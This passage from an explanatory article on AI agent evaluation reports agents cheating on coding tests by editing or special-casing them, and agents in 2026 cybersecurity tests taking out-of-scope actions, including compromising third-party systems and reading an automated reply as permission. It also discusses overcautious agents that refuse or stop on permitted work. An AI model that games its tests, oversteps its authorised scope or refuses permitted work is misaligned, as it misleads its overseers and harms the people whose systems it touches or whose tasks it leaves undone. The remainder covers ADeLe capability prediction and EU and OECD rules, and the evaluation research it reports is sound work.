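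Some of the cheating also seems to have come from a test that gave the agent no effective way to stop. The strict prompt already included an instruction to stop, but the harness kept returning failed tests and a prompt for another submission. The stop option let the model end the run by submitting a set phrase. With this option, cheating fell sharply for the two OpenAI models but changed much less for Opus 4.1. Zhong and colleagues did not record stops as a separate outcome, so it is unclear how many of the avoided cheats became useful reports.

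Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost nothing, but the models then did worse on the ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only prevented edits and preserved ordinary performance, but models could still write special cases to pass them. A tester who prevents violations this way can trust the scores more, but learns less about whether the agent would have respected the limit on its own.

### Out-of-scope actions in 2026

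Researchers have also found agents breaking limits in cybersecurity tests, which ask them to attack some systems and leave others alone. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. According to The Decoder, all five models AISI tested tried to cheat, at rates ranging from 7.8% of runs (Claude Mythos Preview) to 14.1% (GPT-5.4). AISI considers these rates lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some attempts. It found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat.

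Three other cases from 2026 involved actions outside an authorised scope:

- In July, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and had obtained information that helped them cheat, according to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*.
- In August, AISI reported that agents in its own tests had taken 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5.
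- In September, AISI published a simulated test in which pre-release GPT-6 Astra completed an out-of-scope attack in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

Unclear instructions may have contributed to some of these results. In the August case, the agents had no explicit instructions on how they could use their internet access, and OpenAI reports that AISI named this as a possible cause. In the July study, models often described their cheating as permitted, perhaps because they had misunderstood the rules. But in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. In the simulated test, Astra still occasionally completed an out-of-scope attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to state the scope more clearly.

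Astra also often asked for permission first, which neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor GPT-5.5 ever did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. These runs still count as breaking a limit, since the reply did not change the scope. But they differ from runs where an agent never asks, and the tester could have avoided the ambiguity by answering yes or no.

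A test by OpenAI ranked the same two models in the opposite order. It gave models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would exceed their authorised scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and Astra did so in none. The two results can both be correct, because the tests differ and a model may respect a limit in one situation and break it in another. Neither result establishes that Astra is generally better or worse at keeping within its limits. A result of zero also does not rule out rare failures. If a model breaks no limits in 100 independent runs, its true failure rate could still be about 3%.

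AISI says the main weakness of its test is simulation awareness, since Astra may have behaved differently after noticing signs that the environment was not real. It could have taken more risks because nothing seemed to be at stake, or fewer because it recognised that it was being tested.

### The opposite error

A tester who worries only about broken limits may penalise useful initiative. If she marks down every route she did not expect, the agent in the folder task loses credit for finding the upload tool, even though that is the flexibility she wanted to measure. An agent can also get a perfect record on limits by refusing every task.

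Stating in advance what the agent may and may not do reduces both errors. For the folder task, the instructions could state that the agent may use any installed tool, must not change permissions, and should stop and report if it can't continue. The tester then has a basis for accepting an unexpected tool and rejecting a permissions change. If the agent may ask for an exception, someone has to be available to give a clear answer.

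To check whether the agent's behaviour depends on what it is permitted to do, she can write matched versions of the task. Suppose she removes the upload tool, so that changing the folder's permissions is the only way to save the report. She then writes two versions that differ only in whether the agent may make this change. The agent should complete the task if the change is allowed and stop if it is forbidden. *AgentAbstain* (2026) uses this kind of pair, in which a single controlled difference determines whether the agent should act.

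The next table gives invented results for three agents on 50 such pairs. For simplicity, each agent either stops in the forbidden version or breaks the limit.

| Result | Agent P | Agent Q | Agent R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the allowed version | 47 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 47 of 50 |
| Stopped in the forbidden version | 48 of 50 | 48 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Got both versions right | 45 of 50 | 3 of 50 | 7 of 50 |
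| Stopped in the forbidden version, among pairs where it completed the allowed one | 45 of 47 (96%) | 3 of 5 (60%) | 7 of 47 (15%) |

P and Q look equally careful if the tester uses only the forbidden versions. The allowed versions show that Q rarely completes the task even with permission, so most of its stops are poor evidence of restraint. It may be too cautious or may not know how to change the permissions. R has the skill but mostly ignores the limit. *AgentAbstain* reports all four measures. The last is the most useful for judging restraint because it includes only pairs where the agent has shown that it can do the task, though Q has only five such pairs.

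Explicit permissions can make a test unrealistic, because people rarely list every limit when they ask for something. A user who asks an agent to free up disk space may not think to forbid deleting the family photographs. A third version of each task that doesn't mention the permission can show what the agent assumes. The tester should report those results separately, because the agent has no stated rule to break. She can ask several people beforehand which actions they would accept from a human assistant doing the same task. If nearly all of them would object to an action, she can treat it as a limit the agent should have recognised. If they disagree with each other, the agent should have asked before acting.

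## Predicting performance on tasks that were not tested

People use AI systems for far more tasks than anyone can test, so they have to use results on the tested tasks to predict how a system will do on the rest. They usually start from the system's average score on the tested tasks, which depends on the choice of tasks as well as on the system.

### Why an average score predicts little

*Not a Number* (Burnell, Burden and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that has to navigate to a reward and succeeds in 50 of 100 trials. A tester then adds 1,000 trials in which the reward is directly in front of the agent. If the agent succeeds in all of these, its overall success rate rises to 95.5% (1,050 of 1,100), although it is no better at navigating. Someone who needs the agent for routes like those in the first 100 trials should still expect it to fail half the time.

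Systems with similar averages can also fail in different ways. Burnell and colleagues reanalysed the results of 68 agents from the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition whose tasks imitate experiments on animal cognition. Two agents, Juohmaru and Sparklemotion, had similar success rates at reaching a reward in an open arena. Juohmaru did well when the reward was large and close, so its limits were predictable. Sparklemotion's results depended little on size or distance, but it did better when the reward was on its left, which should not matter.

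Their remedy is to group the trials by features that make the task harder, such as distance, and then average the groups' success rates. The 1,000 easy trials would all fall into one group, which would count once. Each group's success rate can also help predict the result of a new trial that resembles the trials in that group.

### How ADeLe rates tasks and models

Distance is easy to measure in an arena, but a legal question and a chemistry problem have no such feature in common. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, therefore rate every task by the abilities it demands. Their method, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), works like this:

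1. The researchers wrote rubrics for 18 demands, with levels from 0 (none) to 5 or more. Eleven are cognitive abilities such as attention, logical reasoning and working out what other people believe. Five are kinds of knowledge. The last two are how unusual the task is and how long it would take a competent person. A separate rating gives the chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.
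2. GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 written questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings agreed closely with the consensus of five people (0.86 on average, where 1 is perfect).
3. Fifteen language models answered the questions. To estimate one ability, the researchers use only questions on which no other demand has a higher level, so that a failure is less likely to have another cause.
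4. They fit a curve that shows how a model's success falls as the demand rises. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. For knowledge of the natural sciences, Llama-3.1-405B reached 4.3.
5. To predict success on new questions, they train a random forest, a program that combines many decision trees, on the model's own results. It takes the 19 ratings of a question and returns a probability that the model will answer correctly.

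Zhou and colleagues give the example of a system whose levels on four abilities are 1, 2, 4 and 2. The system will probably fail a task that demands levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is too low. But their main results come from the random forest, which doesn't use the ability levels. Accurate predictions therefore support the question ratings more directly than the ability profile.

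The ratings can also show what a benchmark measures. *Nature* published the study on 1 April 2026. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) lists among the study's main findings that benchmarks often test abilities they weren't designed to test. In a 2026 essay, the ADeLe Team compared the abilities that 14 benchmarks claim to measure with those they actually measure. Nine of them measured none of the abilities they claimed to. A benchmark whose questions require the claimed ability can still fail this check if they cover too narrow a range of levels.

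### How accurate the predictions were

Zhou and colleagues compared the random forest with two predictors that used the text of each question instead of its ratings. One summarised the words as a list of numbers, and the other was a small Llama model they trained to predict success.

The main measure is AUROC, the probability that the predictor gave a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model answered correctly than to a randomly chosen question it got wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5, and so does predicting the average score for every question, which doesn't distinguish between questions. The results below are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the stronger ones.

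| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Summary of the words | Trained Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Tasks withheld from the predictor | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| Whole benchmarks withheld | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings predicted performance no better than the trained Llama did, but they required much less computation. Once the ratings existed, training took 4 seconds on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the Llama. The ratings gave more accurate predictions on withheld material. The predictor that used a summary of the words did worse than guessing on new benchmarks, probably because it had learned which words were associated with success in the old ones.

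The predictions worsened more on withheld benchmarks for the reasoning models. For GPT-4o, AUROC fell only from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on withheld benchmarks. For OpenAI's o1, the strongest model in the study, it fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues partly blame a shortage of very hard questions. Because o1 answered 84% of the questions correctly, the predictor had few failures to learn from.

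The study also measured calibration, which is how closely the predicted chances of success match the actual success rates. On withheld benchmarks, the average error was 3.7 percentage points with the ratings and 12.1 with the trained Llama. For o1 the error was 1.5 points, but a predictor that gave every familiar question an 84% chance would also be well calibrated for o1, even though it could not distinguish easy questions from hard ones.

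Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports that the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. This resembles the AUROC of 0.88 in the preprint, but AUROC is not accuracy, and that figure was for familiar tasks. GPT-4o's AUROC on withheld tasks was 0.85. For comparison, a predictor that always predicted success would have been 71% accurate, because GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly.

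### Working out which ability is missing

ADeLe isolates an ability by leaving out questions that demand more of another ability. This is difficult when a task always needs several abilities. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) instead estimates the abilities together.

In their example, an agent fails to find a reward hidden behind one of three walls. It may not have understood that a hidden object still exists, it may have forgotten which wall to look behind, or it may have been unable to get there. If the same agent does well on other tasks that need memory or complicated navigation, the first explanation becomes more likely.

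As an example with invented numbers, suppose the tester starts out 80% confident that the agent has each of the three abilities. Suppose also that an agent always fails a task if it lacks an ability the task needs, and otherwise fails 10% of the time by accident.

- After one failure on the hidden-reward task, the probability that the agent does not understand hidden objects is 37%.
- After it passes a memory task and a navigation task, the probability is 71%. The other 29% is the chance that the failure was an accident.
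- After it fails a second hidden-reward task, the probability is 96%.

The tester can then predict that the agent will fail a new task that involves hidden objects, even if the setting looks different.

Burden and colleagues applied the method to 68 Animal-AI agents on 69 tasks. They estimated how well each agent could see and navigate, whether it favoured one side, and how much of its behaviour remained unexplained. They multiplied the chance of seeing the reward by the chance of reaching it, because good navigation can't make up for poor sight. Some mid-ranked agents were noticeably better at seeing than navigating, or the reverse, and a few strongly favoured the left or right.

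The calculation for one agent doesn't depend on the results of any other, which is useful when new systems appear every month. But the tester has to decide in advance which abilities matter and how they combine. If she leaves one out, its effects will look like random noise or a weakness in another ability.

### How much a system can do and how evenly

A curve of success against difficulty contains two kinds of information. The area under it measures capability, or how far up the scale the system's successes reach. The shape measures generality, or how consistently the system solves everything up to that level. One way to calculate generality is

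spread = √[capability × (2 × average difficulty of the successes − capability)]

generality = 1 ÷ spread

In an invented example, difficulty runs from 0 to 10, with equally many tasks at each level.

| System | What it solves | Average score | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder | 50% | 5 | 0 | Unlimited |
| B | Half the tasks at every difficulty: all the number puzzles and none of the word puzzles | 50% | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |
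| C | Everything up to difficulty 2 and nothing harder | 20% | 2 | 0 | Unlimited |

A and B have the same average and the same capability, but the difficulty of a new task is enough to predict the result only for A. Difficulty doesn't help predict B's result, so the user has to know what kind of puzzle the task is. C is fully general but can only do simple things, so a high generality figure alone doesn't show that a system is powerful. The difficulty curve used by Dhar and colleagues would distinguish A from B, but the expected score they call generality would not.

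These predictions depend on the choice of difficulty scale. If the scale reflects what people find hard, a system with different strengths may look erratic on it. Zhou and colleagues mention models that solve very hard university-level mathematics problems but get some basic arithmetic wrong.

### Where predictions can go wrong

A withheld benchmark is new to the predictor, but in ADeLe it is still a set of written questions, mostly from work published at AI conferences. The rubrics don't cover robots or spatial navigation. Nobody can rate the demands of a game with unexplained rules without first working out the rules, and someone who has done so may rate the solution as easy and overlook the work of finding it.

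Ratings of the instruction also don't reflect novelty in the environment. If only the environment changed, a rater who saw only the instruction would give both versions of the task the same levels, so a prediction based on those levels would not account for any adaptation gap.

Even the two scales that seem closest to generalisation are weak evidence of it. One rates how unusual a question is. Novelty depends on the system, but GPT-4o gives each question a single rating for all models and has no access to their training data. The other scale covers learning and abstraction, and on these questions it correlates so strongly with other scales (above 0.8 in two cases) that the test can hardly separate them. The models also answer each question in writing without any chance to practise, so the results can't show how quickly a model would learn a new task.

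A more basic doubt is whether the abilities that psychologists found in people are the right ones for AI. Psychologists often look for abilities with factor analysis, which uses many people's test scores to find a few underlying abilities that would explain why some scores rise and fall together. The ADeLe Team argues that this works poorly for AI models because the population of models changes so fast. If every model in a generation has an ability, it explains none of the differences between them and the analysis won't find it. Separate analyses of language models have found one, two and three underlying factors.

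Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, has a related weakness because its scale depends on which models and benchmarks are used to calculate it. According to the ADeLe Team, Anthropic discusses the same limitation in its system card for Mythos.

ADeLe avoids that problem by fixing its list of abilities in advance, but the list draws on research into people and animals. The team replies that the starting list matters little if it leads to good predictions. This is a good answer for someone who only wants predictions, but a weaker defence of the profiles. Zhou and colleagues found that six of the ratings predicted success about as well as all 19, so the predictions cannot show that a model really has 18 separate abilities.

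The relation between task demands and success in earlier models may not hold for a new one. Zhou and colleagues train a separate predictor for each model, so a new model has to answer the questions before they can predict its performance. Stronger models also exceed the range that the questions cover well. Some estimated abilities are already above 5, where there are very few questions, and the curves used to estimate them include an artificial point that assumes no success at level 20. That point carries half the total weight in the fit, so the highest ability estimates depend partly on this assumption. The 15 models in the preprint are much weaker than the current leading models.

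Changing the harness could have a similar effect, judging by GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores. A profile is therefore best treated as describing one model in one setup.

It also leaves out what a system tends to do with its abilities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses ADeLe and argues for measuring propensities as well as capabilities.

Before relying on a prediction, a user can check it on a small sample of the new work. Suppose the method predicts 80% success and the system completes 30 of 50 sample tasks, or 60%. If the prediction were right, a result that low would occur in about one sample in a thousand. The user should then trust the sample over the prediction and look for a demand missing from the ratings.

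### What regulators and developers ask for

The EU's AI Act refers to the ability to learn new tasks in its rules on general-purpose models with systemic risk. Under Article 51, a model belongs in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. *Annex XIII* (2024) lists criteria that the Commission "shall take into account" in such decisions, including the model's size, training data and computing power. Item (e) covers benchmarks and evaluations of the model's capabilities, including the number of tasks it can do without additional training and its "adaptability to learn new, distinct tasks".

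The item specifies no test or minimum score. Article 51 does set a numerical threshold, but for computing power. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). Adaptability is therefore one consideration in an overall judgement. Its inclusion in the list is consistent with the argument that a system needs wider checks if it can act competently in unfamiliar situations.

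The wording also does not specify what counts as learning. A developer could show that a model needs little feedback to solve unfamiliar tasks, as in ARC-AGI-3, or that experience on some tasks reduces the effort it needs on others, as in Continual-ARC. Both seem to fit the wording. A small adaptation gap fits less well, because it is evidence of flexibility on tasks the agent could already do.

Under Recital 111 of the EU AI Act, thresholds, tools and benchmarks for assessing high-impact capabilities should be "strong predictors of generality". An average over familiar tasks hardly meets this standard, and even ADeLe's predictions weakened on new benchmarks. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) argue that established benchmarks were not designed to measure the systemic risks the Act addresses. To find the gaps, they used language models to match 194,955 benchmark questions with the capabilities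 and propensities in the EU's list.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, takes a descriptive approach. The OECD published its AI Capability Indicators in 2025 as a trial version with nine scales of five levels each. Several levels mention learning or adapting:

- On the language scale, a system at level 3 improves through further training by its developers. At level 5, it can learn any language from a small amount of data and keeps adapting as it is used.
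- On the problem-solving scale, a system at level 4 learns from past experience and improves its later performance.

The OECD placed the most advanced language models of the time at roughly level 3 for language, partly because they did not adapt after training. Experts assign the levels after reviewing benchmarks and example systems. The levels help policymakers compare AI with human skills, but reaching a given level does not trigger a decision. The levels also combine abilities that may not develop together. Level 5 for language requires humour and a sense of style as well as continuous learning, so a system that learned new languages quickly but was poor at humour would be hard to place on the scale.

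Google DeepMind proposed a list of abilities for measuring progress towards AGI in March 2026. The ADeLe Team considers it better grounded than an earlier definition of AGI by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, which gives an AI system a percentage score based on categories of human ability. The team objects that neither proposal rates tasks and systems on common scales, which in its view limits how well they can predict performance on a new task. The team is promoting a rival method, but the objection is reasonable, because a company that knows only that a model scores 70% for learning cannot tell whether a particular task needs more than that.
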